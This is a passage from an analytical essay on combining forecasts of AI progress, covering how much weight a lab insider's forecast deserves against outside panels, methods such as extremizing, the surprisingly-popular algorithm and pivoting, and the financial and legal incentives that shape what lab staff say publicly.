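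Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes a similar division with the example of a weather forecaster. Someone who fully adopts the forecaster's probability of rain defers to both her information and her judgement. If she is drunk, her judgement is poor even if her data is excellent. If she is sober but doesn't know that you have secretly been seeding the clouds, her judgement is still good but her information is incomplete. In the second case, Elga argues, you should adopt the probability she would give if you told her about the seeding.

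Let P′(H) be the adviser's probability for an event H, and let X be any evidence you have that the adviser lacks. If the adviser has all your evidence, your probability should be P′(H). Otherwise, it should be P′(H | X), the adviser's probability given X.

Adjusting the insider's forecast for what only the outsiders know is better than averaging the two forecasts. Suppose the insider gives a 70% chance that the capability arrives within the year and the outsiders give 10%, but only the outsiders know that a data centre the lab was counting on will open late. Suppose also that such a delay is half as likely if the capability arrives within the year as if it doesn't. The insider's odds of 7 to 3 then fall by half, to 7 to 6, which is a probability of 54%. If the outsiders' news had instead doubled the odds, the right forecast would be 82%. No average of 10% and 70% can be that high, because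 an average always lies between the forecasts.

When the insider has the evidence and the outsiders have the better judgement, the best forecast would come from an outsider who had seen the insider's evidence. Secrecy usually prevents that. The outsiders then have to treat the insider's forecast of 70% as a clue to what the insider saw, and decide what they would have concluded from the same evidence. For instance, if they know that the insider tends to double the odds after any impressive demonstration, they can halve the insider's odds, which lowers the forecast from 70% to 54%.

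Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right outside idealised cases. If a forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster. An insider's number can likewise be so surprising that an error becomes the most likely explanation. Evidence from an unreleased model might well justify going from 10% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 21. Going from 10% to 99.99% multiplies the odds by about 90,000, and it is more likely that the insider has misunderstood the question or is exaggerating.

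But outsiders should be careful about using the disagreement itself as evidence against the insider. Elga argues that if you consider someone as good a judge as yourself, it would be absurd to conclude that you are better just because you keep disagreeing and assume the other person made most of the mistakes. The same objection applies to outsiders who start out thinking the insider's judgement is as good as theirs, then discount the insider's 70% only because it is far from their own 10%. They need an independent reason to discount it, such as the insider's record or financial interests.

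### What the insider may be missing

The nested result holds only if the insider has all the outsiders' evidence. An insider lacks some knowledge of rival labs, and outsiders who talk to staff at several companies might have part of it.

Access to evidence is also not enough if the insider doesn't use it. In their model of forecasters with different information, Satopää and colleagues count as a person's information only what that person uses. An insider who has read about the many AI products that came out later than planned, but ignores them when giving a date, doesn't have that information in this sense. Outsiders may be better at using such base rates, which are the frequencies of similar events in the past, because they have no exciting AI model to distract them. If so, their forecast reflects information that the insider's doesn't.

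Whether the insider has already used the public evidence can change the right aggregate, by an amount that depends on the starting probability. Suppose everyone would have given 30% before seeing any evidence, then private evidence moved the insider to 70% and public evidence moved the outsiders to 10%. If the insider's 70% already takes the public evidence into account, the right aggregate is 70%. If the insider has ignored the public evidence, and the two bodies of evidence are independent, both forecasts should count. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) gives the formula for this case. For two forecasters, it multiplies their odds and divides by the starting odds, so that the starting point isn't counted twice. Here that gives (7/3 × 1/9) ÷ (3/7) = 49/81, a probability of about 38%.

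The same two numbers therefore support an aggregate of 70% or 38%, depending on whether the insider used what the outsiders knew. If everyone had started at 10%, the formula would give 70% in both cases, because the outsiders would have stayed at their starting point and would have no evidence to add. How much weight a panel of outsiders deserves thus depends partly on whether their number reflects something they have learned or only the base rate, which is how often such things happen in general. A panel that offers only the base rate still deserves some weight if the insider has neglected it.

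### How much bias full weight can bear

An insider can have better information than the outsiders and still be biased. Let b be the size of the bias in months, such as how much too early the insider's dates are on average. The insider's average squared error is then sᵢ² + b². If the outsiders have no bias, following the insider alone still beats following the outsiders alone as long as

b² < sₒ² − sᵢ².

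If the insider's typical random error is 6 months and the outsiders' is 12, the insider can be biased by up to √108, or about 10.4 months. This limit is large because we assumed that the insider's random error is half the outsiders'.

A short lead leaves the insider much less room for bias on distant questions. In the random-walk model, with a lead of L months and a horizon of H months, sᵢ² equals sₒ²(H − L)/H, so the insider beats the outsiders only if the insider's bias is smaller than sₒ√(L/H). The table uses the 2.5-month lead and measures errors in months of AI progress. It keeps the outsiders' typical error at 12 months for every horizon, which is unrealistic but isolates the effect of the horizon.

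| Horizon | Largest bias at which the insider alone beats the outsiders alone | Best weight on an insider with a 6-month bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.0 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 5.5 months | 45% |
| 2 years | 3.9 months | 29% |
| 5 years | 2.4 months | 14% |

The last column applies if the insider's information contains the outsiders' and the person combining the forecasts knows roughly how large the bias is but can't correct it, perhaps because its direction is unclear. The best weight on the insider is then

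w = (sₒ² − sᵢ²) / (sₒ² − sᵢ² + b²).

With no bias, the insider's weight is 1, which is the nested result. When b reaches the limit in the table, the weight is exactly one half, so an insider who only just beats the outsiders should get only half the weight.

A bias does no harm if its size and direction are known. If a forecaster's dates have been five months too early on average and they now predict 12 months, we can correct the forecast to 17 months and give it full weight. But this correction requires a record of past forecasts, and a bias on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

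In reality the outsiders' error grows with the horizon. If it grows with the square root of the horizon, as in the random-walk model, and reaches 12 months at five years, the limit on the insider's bias is about 2.4 months at every horizon. But the insider's bias probably grows too, and faster. Someone who overestimates the pace of AI progress by 10% will be too optimistic by 0.3 months of progress on a three-month question and by 6 months on a five-year question. They will beat the outsiders up to a horizon of about two years and lose to them after that. So the same insider could deserve almost all the weight on a question about next quarter but little on one about 2031.

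These calculations favour the outsiders by assuming that they have no bias. In Todd's comparison of past forecasts, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. If the outsiders also have a bias, its square is added to the right-hand side of the condition. If an outside panel is 6 months too pessimistic at the five-year horizon, with the same random error of 12 months, the limit on the insider's bias rises from 2.4 to 6.5 months. An insider's optimism is therefore a weaker reason to discount their forecast when the panel has a record of underestimating progress.

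### When nobody knows who is better informed

It isn't always clear which forecaster knows more, for example when a former employee disagrees with an outsider who has heard a detailed leak. In a paper later published in PNAS, Arieli and colleagues studied the case in which one of two calibrated forecasters knows everything the other knows and more, but the person combining the forecasts can't tell which one.

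They measured a rule for combining forecasts by its regret, which is how much worse its expected Brier score is than that of someone who knows all the evidence and how it arose. They then looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Simple averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs when one forecaster knows nothing and says 50%, and the other knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. The average is then always off by 25 percentage points. Following whichever forecast is closer to 0% or 100% has a higher worst-case regret, at least 0.0714, because it can pick the less-informed forecaster. For example, that forecaster may say 20% while the better-informed one, having seen further evidence, has moved up to 70%.

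The best rule gives more weight to the forecast closer to 0% or 100%, but doesn't follow it completely. Arieli and colleagues define the precision of a forecast x as 1/(x(1 − x)), which is lowest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. If the two forecasts are within 40 percentage points of each other, the rule weights them in proportion to their precisions. If they are further apart, it uses the square roots of the precisions instead.

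If we assume the 19 outsiders in the example all have the same evidence, they count as one forecaster. Their forecast of 10% and the insider's 70% are 60 points apart, so the square roots apply. These are 3.33 for the outsiders and 2.18 for the insider, which gives weights of 60% and 40% and a combined forecast of 34%.

This rule has a worst-case regret of 0.0225, and Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule can do better. The hardest case is a pair of forecasts such as 19% and 81%, when either person could be better informed. The only sensible answer is then 50%, which is 31 points away from the better-informed person's forecast, whichever one that is.

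A 34% forecast is a safe answer for someone who has no idea which side knows more, but someone comparing a current lab employee with a panel of outsiders usually has some idea. The rule also favours the outsiders in the example because 10% is further from 50% than 70% is. That makes sense if the outsiders needed evidence to get to 10%. If 10% is just the base rate, only the insider's forecast shows signs of evidence, and the rule gives more weight to the wrong side. The rule also requires that one forecaster know everything the other knows. Arieli and colleagues show that without any restriction on who knows what, no rule can guarantee less regret than always answering 50%.

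Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, extend the result to events that remain uncertain even to someone who knows everything relevant, such as rain given the state of the atmosphere. The rule's worst-case regret is still 0.0225. They also show that the regret falls to zero if one knows how each person's forecasts are usually distributed, because one can then work out who is better informed and follow that person completely.

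A calibrated forecaster with more evidence gives more varied forecasts. In the example with 1,000 questions, the outsiders always say 10%, while the insider says 70% on some and 3.3% on the rest. Someone who knew they were all calibrated could identify the insider from the forecasts alone. This method fails for people who may not be calibrated, because noise also makes forecasts more varied. Checking calibration requires a long list of scored forecasts, which few lab employees have published.

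## How averaging, extremizing and peer predictions treat a lone dissenter

When forecasters have no long record of scored forecasts, people who combine their forecasts usually give each one equal weight. They take an average and often then "extremize" it, moving it away from 50%, because an average tends to be less confident than the group's combined evidence justifies. Extremizing has improved many forecasts of world events, but when one insider disagrees with 19 outsiders, it can move the aggregate even further from the insider's view.

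The usual formula averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor a, which is greater than 1. For N forecasts p₁ to p_N,

log-odds of the aggregate = a × (1/N) × Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, applied a one-parameter formula of this kind to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. When the parameter *a* is 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%, 30% becomes 11%, and 50% stays at 50%.

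### Two reasons to extremize

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why average forecasts are too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If all the available evidence together supports a forecast of 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but 30 or 50 points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't affect the median, because about as many people err in each direction, and averaging log-odds mostly avoids the problem too.

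The other reason is that forecasters know they are missing information. Someone whose evidence points strongly to "yes" may say only 60%, because evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. That is sensible for one person, but if ten people say 60% for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident. This caution affects the median as well as the mean, which is why Baron and colleagues found that extremizing improved both.

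Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In the first year, nearly 2,000 people forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Baron and colleagues took the 80 questions with two possible answers, grouped the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise, and found the factor that gave each group the best Brier score.

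| Forecasts combined | Best factor | Brier score before extremizing | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians needed smaller factors than the means, which makes sense if only missing information affects medians. The self-rated experts also needed smaller factors, presumably because they thought they were missing less information. The scores make extremizing look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose each factor to fit the same questions they scored it on. In later work they also found cases where the best factor was below 1, probably because the forecasters were already overconfident.

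The usual extremizing formula treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing, which is often wrong. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give an average of 30% for rain tomorrow, they have some evidence for rain, so extremizing should raise the 30%, but the usual formula would lower it. Extremizing should move forecasts away from the base rate instead, so a forecaster extremizing predictions about AI needs to know the base rate of the event in question.

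### How the right factor depends on shared evidence

The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the coin example from the first section, it is 1 if the two forecasters saw the same flip, which leaves the aggregate at 2/3, and 2 if they saw different flips, which raises it to 4/5. If ten people had each seen a different flip land heads, the right factor would be 10 and the odds would be 1,024 to 1, but if all ten had watched the same flip, the odds would still be 2 to 1.

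Satopää and colleagues turned this into a general model, the partial information framework. In its main version, the evidence about an event is a pool of many tiny pieces, some for it and some against. The event happens if the pieces in favour outweigh those against. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives the best probability estimate based on that part. All forecasters are calibrated, and they disagree only because they see different parts of the evidence.

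The information overlap, λ, is the share of one forecaster's evidence that another also has. Suppose that N forecasters have equal amounts of evidence and every pair has the same overlap. If each holds only a small part of the pool, the right factor is roughly

a = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

Satopää and colleagues measure this on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds. For 20 forecasters, the formula gives these factors:

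| Information overlap | Right factor for 20 forecasters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1 |

A little overlap reduces the factor a lot. Adding more forecasters doesn't raise it much, because it can never exceed 1/λ. With an overlap of 50%, even a thousand forecasters justify a factor of only 2. A factor of 2.5 is right for 20 forecasters if they share about 37% of their evidence.

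The researchers tested a version of this model on forecasts that 44 superforecasters made on 123 questions in the second year of the tournament. The method estimates how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps from the forecasts themselves, since people who share evidence tend to give similar numbers. Its Brier score was 0.123, against 0.132 for the plain mean and 0.128 for the mean of the log-odds. The 7% improvement over the plain mean is smaller than the improvements in the first-year data, though the forecasters and questions were different. Satopää and colleagues also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. They attribute this to team members already knowing most of what there is to know and sharing it with each other, so that combining their forecasts adds little.

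Outside forecasters of AI progress also share many of their sources, so they are probably more like a superforecaster team than 2,000 scattered volunteers. Extremizing their combined forecast by a large factor from the volunteer data would overstate how much separate evidence they have.

### The 19-against-1 example

Here is what the standard methods do with 19 forecasts of 10% and one of 70%.

| Method | Aggregate |
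|---|---|
| Median | 10% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 11.5% |
| Mean | 13% |
| Mean of the log-odds, extremized by 2.5 away from 50% | 0.6% |
| Mean of the log-odds, extremized by 2.5 away from a 10% base rate | 14% |

Extremizing away from 50% moves the aggregate from 11.5% to 0.6%, further from the insider's forecast. If all 20 people had said 10%, the result would have been 0.4%, so the insider's dissent makes almost no difference. If the insider is calibrated and has all the outsiders' evidence, a forecast of 0.6% has an expected Brier score of 0.69, compared with 0.21 for the insider's own forecast.

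Extremizing away from the base rate at least moves the forecast in the insider's direction. If the base rate is 10%, the outsiders have no evidence of their own, and only the insider has moved away from it. Averaging has divided the insider's evidence by 20, and an extremizing factor of 2.5 is far too small to undo that. The right factor is 20, which gives exactly 70%.

The best aggregate depends on what evidence the forecasts rest on. If the 19 outsiders all rely on the same public evidence and the insider has it too, the information is nested and the best aggregate is the insider's 70%. Suppose instead that everyone started from a base rate of 30%, and each outsider then found a separate piece of evidence that lowered their forecast to 10%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/27, or about 0.26. The insider's own evidence, which raised 30% to 70%, multiplies the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4.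 Combining all 20 pieces with the base rate gives odds of about 1 to 59 billion, because the outsiders' evidence together far outweighs the insider's.

A forecast of one in 59 billion isn't credible, because it assumes that 19 people found 19 unrelated reasons for doubt, which hardly ever happens. Intermediate cases are more realistic, so the next table keeps the 30% base rate and varies how many separate pieces of evidence the outsiders have that the insider lacks.

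| Separate pieces of evidence the insider lacks | Best aggregate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 19 | about 1 in 59 billion |

In the table, the answer depends on how many pieces of evidence the outsiders have that the insider lacks. It is 70% with none, 38% with one and 14% with two. The number of outsiders doesn't matter, so one piece of evidence shared by 1,900 people still gives 38%. Someone combining the forecasts should therefore find out why the outsiders are at 10%. If they all cite the same slow benchmark trend, which the insider also knows about, they have no such evidence. If one has studied chip supply and another has tested how well current models do real office work, they may have two pieces.

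Simple averages count shared evidence once for every person who has it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to put 20th-century artworks into price bands. The professionals all knew that works selling for more than $30,000 are rare, so they leaned towards low prices. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the right side of $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Each professional had used the base rate sensibly, but the vote counted it once per person. A panel of outside forecasters can likewise overcount the fact that most predicted breakthroughs don't arrive within a year.

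The 20 forecasts are the same in every row of the table, so choosing a row requires some assumption about who knows what.

### Looking for an informed minority in past data

Past questions can provide such an assumption. If small dissenting groups have usually been right, a formula can give the next one more weight. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, tried this on 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, each with about 500 forecasters on average. A minority far above everyone else makes the forecasts lopsided, or skewed, in the upward direction. Their formula extremizes the mean and then adjusts it towards the side with the long tail:

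log-odds of the aggregate = −0.162 + 4.878 × (log-odds of the mean) + 3.080 × (excess skewness)^(1/3).

Excess skewness is how lopsided the forecasts are beyond what one would expect for probabilities with that mean and spread. The researchers estimated the three numbers from questions with known outcomes. The last number is positive, which means that events in these questions were more likely when a minority gave unusually high forecasts and less likely when a minority gave unusually low ones.

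The plain mean had an average Brier score of 0.098. Ordinary extremizing reduced it to 0.061, and adjusting for skewness reduced it further to 0.046. The researchers scored each question using parameters estimated from other questions, so the comparison is fairer than if they had fitted and scored on the same data.

In the 19-against-1 example, the excess skewness is 2.64 and the formula gives 0.6%. Ordinary extremizing, with the factor that best fitted the same data, gives 0.1%. The skewness adjustment raises the estimate about sixfold but leaves it far below 70%. Although the method is designed to give minorities more weight, it gives this dissenter very little because it was fitted to geopolitical questions with all kinds of dissent. Few of those dissenters would have had anything like access to an unreleased model.

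The formula also comes from much larger crowds. Among 500 people, a cluster of 25 at 70% is some sign that several of them know something, but one person at 70% in a panel of 20 could have misread the question. Powell and colleagues point out that they found only a correlation, so informed minorities may not be the reason their adjustment works.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In another approach, Prelec and colleagues ask each person to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. Their algorithm then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

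One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state, and they expected almost everyone to agree. A minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg but expected most people to get it wrong. The actual share of yes votes was lower than the average prediction, so the correct answer, "no", was the surprisingly popular answer.

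Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since the two groups were about equally sure of themselves. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions on which people vote in the same proportions with the same confidence, but which have opposite answers:

| | Philadelphia, capital of Pennsylvania? | Columbia, capital of South Carolina? |
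|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The percentages come from the paper's idealised model, not from the real voters. In the model, people know how common yes votes would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. On the Philadelphia question, yes votes would be very common either way, so 67% is lower than expected. On the Columbia question, they would be rare if the answer were no, so 67% is much higher than expected in that case. People's predictions reflect this knowledge of what to expect, which is missing from the votes alone.

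The researchers tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. The reduction varied by subject, and was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

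These results are impressive, but all of the questions already had answers, and on some of them a minority knew the answer. A lab insider may similarly know next month's benchmark scores. The insider doesn't know whether a capability will arrive within a year, but has better evidence about it than outsiders do. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their method, used ideally, finds the best answer given the available evidence, and that answer can still be wrong.

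In the right conditions, the method follows a lone insider's vote every time. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the insider gives 70% on 100 of them and 3.3% on the rest, while the outsiders always give 10%. If any forecast above 50% counts as a yes vote, outsiders who understand this pattern expect a yes vote from the insider one time in ten and never from each other, so on average they predict that 0.5% of the panel will vote yes. When the insider does vote yes, the actual share is 5%, ten times the prediction, so the algorithm chooses yes. When the insider votes no, the share is zero, which is below the prediction, so the algorithm chooses no.

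But this requires the outsiders to make very precise predictions. If each of them vaguely supposes one or two other people might vote yes, the predicted share rises to between 5% and 10%. The insider's single vote is then no longer surprising, so the algorithm picks the majority answer. Votes also discard a lot of information. An insider whose private evidence raised their forecast from 10% to 40% would still vote no, like everyone else.

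### Pivoting

Pivoting applies the same idea to numerical forecasts. Palley and Soll introduced it in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (2019). Its simplest version has four steps:

1. Ask each person for their own forecast.
2. Ask each person to guess the average forecast of everyone else.
3. Calculate the average of the forecasts, F, and the average of the guesses, G.
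4. Move F away from G by the distance between them, so that the aggregate is F + (F − G).

Evidence that everyone has affects F and G about equally, because people know that others have it too. Private evidence affects people's own forecasts more than their guesses about others, who haven't seen it. The difference F − G therefore comes from private evidence, which the plain average underweights. Adding the difference to that average partly corrects this.

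*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) describes the usual model, in which a crowd contains laypeople and "mavens". Laypeople have only the shared evidence, so they expect others' forecasts to match their own, while mavens also have private evidence and expect others' forecasts to differ from theirs. A gap between a person's own forecast and their guess of others' forecasts may therefore indicate private information, and can help identify an insider who has no track record.

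In the 19-against-1 example, the insider knows the public evidence and correctly predicts that the outsiders will say 10%. Each outsider also predicts that the other 19 forecasts will average 10%, because the outsiders don't know what the insider has seen. Those forecasts actually average 13.2%, since they include the insider's, so each outsider's prediction is 3.2 percentage points too low. The error is this small only because the insider's forecast is one of the 19 being averaged.

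Pivoting can also distinguish cases in which the forecasts are identical. Suppose the base rate is 30% and each outsider has separate evidence, which was equally likely to leave them at 10% or 50%. An outsider who ended up at 10% can't assume the others did too, and should expect their forecasts to average about 26%. The table compares this with the nested case. "Double pivot" means moving away from G by twice the distance, and I have set negative results to zero.

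| | Insider has all the outsiders' evidence | Each outsider has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast, F | 13% | 13% |
| Average guess about others, G | 10% | about 26% |
| Simple pivot | 16% | about 0% |
| Double pivot | 19% | 0% |
| Best aggregate | 70% | almost 0% |

The 20 forecasts are the same in both columns, but the guesses differ. Pivoting moves the aggregate in the right direction in both cases, and about as far as it should when the outsiders are right. But when the insider is right, pivoting moves the aggregate only a small part of the way from 13% to 70%.

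This is because the best pivot size depends on how many people have private evidence. If they make up a share p of a large crowd and give their private evidence a weight w in their own forecasts, the best aggregate is approximately F + (F − G)/(pw). The simple pivot is right when everyone has private evidence and nobody relies on shared evidence, so that p and w are both 1. With one insider in 20, p is 5%, so F − G should be multiplied by about 20. In the example, multiplying it by exactly 19 gives 70%.

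Such a large multiple also magnifies small mistakes. If the outsiders guess that others will average 11%, not 10%, a multiple of 19 gives 52%. If they guess 12%, it gives 34%. We can't expect people's guesses to be accurate to within one percentage point. Rilling proves that, in a large crowd that fits the model, 2 is the largest multiple that never has a higher expected error than the plain mean, whatever p and w are. But this double pivot gives up most of what a lone insider could contribute.

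### How pivoting did in experiments

Palley and Soll ran the most relevant experiments, in which people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. Everyone saw the same set of flips, and some people also saw extra ones. Rilling later used the data to compare methods. The typical errors below are in percentage points.

| Who saw extra flips | Mean | Simple pivot | Double pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
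| Everyone, each seeing different ones | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each seeing different ones | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all seeing the same ones | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The last row is the closest to the case of several employees of one lab who have used the same unreleased model. Pivoting helped least there, reducing the error by about 8%, and the improvement could easily have been due to chance. If insiders have the same private evidence, adding more of them to the crowd helps less than it seems to.

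The double pivot beat the plain mean in all 12 experiments that Rilling examined, and in eight it beat every other method tested. It did well on calorie counts, grocery prices and trivia. The two experiments on basketball games are closer to forecasting, since even good evidence can't settle who will win. In those, the double pivot reduced the typical error by only 3% and less than 1%.

Palley and Soll also found that the simple pivot worked best for coins that land heads about half the time, and less well for coins that nearly always land the same way. This suggests it may work less well for questions about AI capabilities, on which outside panels often give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

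Another method uses the guesses to weight each person separately instead of moving the average. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, choose weights intended to bring the average closer to what someone with everyone's evidence would say. Such a method could in principle give an insider almost all the weight, which a fixed pivot can't do, but it has to estimate more from the same few answers. In the coin experiment where some people all saw the same extra flips, its typical error was 8.7 points, slightly larger than the simple pivot's.

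### Eccentrics, imitators and familiar dissenters

Peer predictions show who expects to disagree with the crowd, but that person may not know more than the others. Suppose the person at 70% has no access to any lab but believes that AI progress is about to speed up sharply. They can still predict that most forecasters will say 10%. If the outsiders also predict that most will say 10%, the algorithm receives the same numbers as it would if the person were a real insider, so it gives the same answer. Someone can also imitate an insider deliberately by using the panel's last published forecast as their peer prediction.

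Prelec and colleagues note that people could also lie to help an answer win, by predicting fewer votes for it than they expect. They suggest paying people according to the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions of the vote and answers that turn out more common than predicted. This makes lying less attractive but doesn't help with a sincere eccentric.

The outsiders' guesses provide some protection against a habitual dissenter, because these methods give extra weight only to dissent that the outsiders didn't expect. If everyone knows that one member of the panel says 70% to every question like this, each outsider will guess that the other members average 13.2%. F and G are then both 13%, and pivoting leaves the mean unchanged. That member's forecast still counts as one of the 20 but gets no extra weight.

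The same protection can work against a real insider. Lab executives have been predicting rapid progress in public for years, so outsiders already expect them to give high numbers. When new evidence leads an executive to say 70%, outsiders will have expected an answer of about 70% anyway, and the algorithm can't distinguish the evidence from the usual optimism. By the time outside forecasters changed their forecasts in November 2026, insiders' short timelines were no longer a surprise, whether or not they were right. An insider who had always been cautious and then said 70% would get more credit, as would an employee whose views nobody outside the lab knew.

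Publishing forecasts creates a similar problem. If people can see the current average before they guess it, their guesses will be close to it, F − G will be near zero, and pivoting will have almost no effect. Many AI forecasts appear on public websites that show a running average. To use peer predictions there, the organisers would have to collect everyone's forecasts and guesses before showing anyone the results.

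## Incentives that distort what lab staff say

An insider who gives a 70% chance that a capability will arrive within the year may privately think the chance is higher or lower. Lab staff mostly speak in interviews, online posts and company documents, where nobody scores their accuracy and other rewards matter more. Some of these rewards encourage insiders to make progress sound faster than they think it is. Others encourage them to make it sound slower, so outsiders can't correct for the distortion by lowering every insider's forecast. Insiders can also be sincerely too optimistic, but that is an error rather than an effect of incentives.

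### Reasons to overstate progress

The most obvious incentive is money, since lab employees usually own shares in their company. Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO plans* (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion in its initial public offering (IPO). At that valuation, a 1% change in the share price is worth $14 billion.

Lab staff still have a financial incentive even if they plan to give the money away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the Anthropic founders' $112 billion giving pledge and a scheme in which the company matches employees' donations by up to three to one. The value of both depends on the share price, so an employee who wants to give everything to charity has more to give when investors expect fast progress.

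The company also needs investors' confidence to pay for its plans. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus, which describes the company to investors, and concluded that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. An executive who tells investors that AI research is about to speed up is therefore also telling them that the plan is working.

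Labs compete for researchers too, and many researchers would like to join the project that is about to succeed. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a memo to staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". The same memo introduced a new lab and listed the people Meta had just hired from its rivals.

Dramatic claims get attention on social media, often before anyone has checked them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers he didn't know about (TechCrunch, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*, 2025). Weil deleted the post. It may have been an honest mistake, and AI has since solved many problems that really were open, but few people would have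 shared a post saying that GPT-5 had found existing solutions.

People who want governments to regulate AI or slow it down have another reason to make progress sound fast, even if they own no shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Someone with that view might choose the most alarming forecast they can defend. An outside assessor could have the same motive, so a rule against owning equity doesn't remove every incentive to exaggerate.

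### Reasons to understate progress

Insiders often can't mention their best evidence because it is a trade secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment and keeps fuller private versions of its public risk reports. An employee who can't explain a high forecast may instead give a lower one that public evidence supports, or say nothing.

Labs have also used money to discourage criticism. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024, Vox) reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report, and whistleblower laws protect some disclosures. But large companies usually decide which employees may speak to journalists, and someone who causes an embarrassing headline may not get permission again.

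Executives also face legal liability for what they tell investors. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement for a share offering contains a materially false claim or a misleading omission. The company can't defend itself by showing that it believed the claim. US law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in IPOs. Lawyers therefore have good reason to delete confident predictions and list every risk they can think of.

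Anthropic's prospectus shows how incentives affect what a lab says. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that Anthropic had downplayed the danger quite a lot by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a long list of risks protects the company in court and mild wording helps it sell shares. In *AI #192*, a weekly review of AI news, Mowshowitz (2026) also notes that Anthropic tells investors something different from what it tells other people.

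A lab may have promised to take costly measures once its models become capable enough. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause. Under a rule like this, a company saves money and time by concluding that its model is just below the next level.

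### What Anthropic told investors about its own acceleration

All these pressures bear on one sentence that Anthropic added to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November. Rijo found new language about safety in the amendment. Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

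The current policy is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

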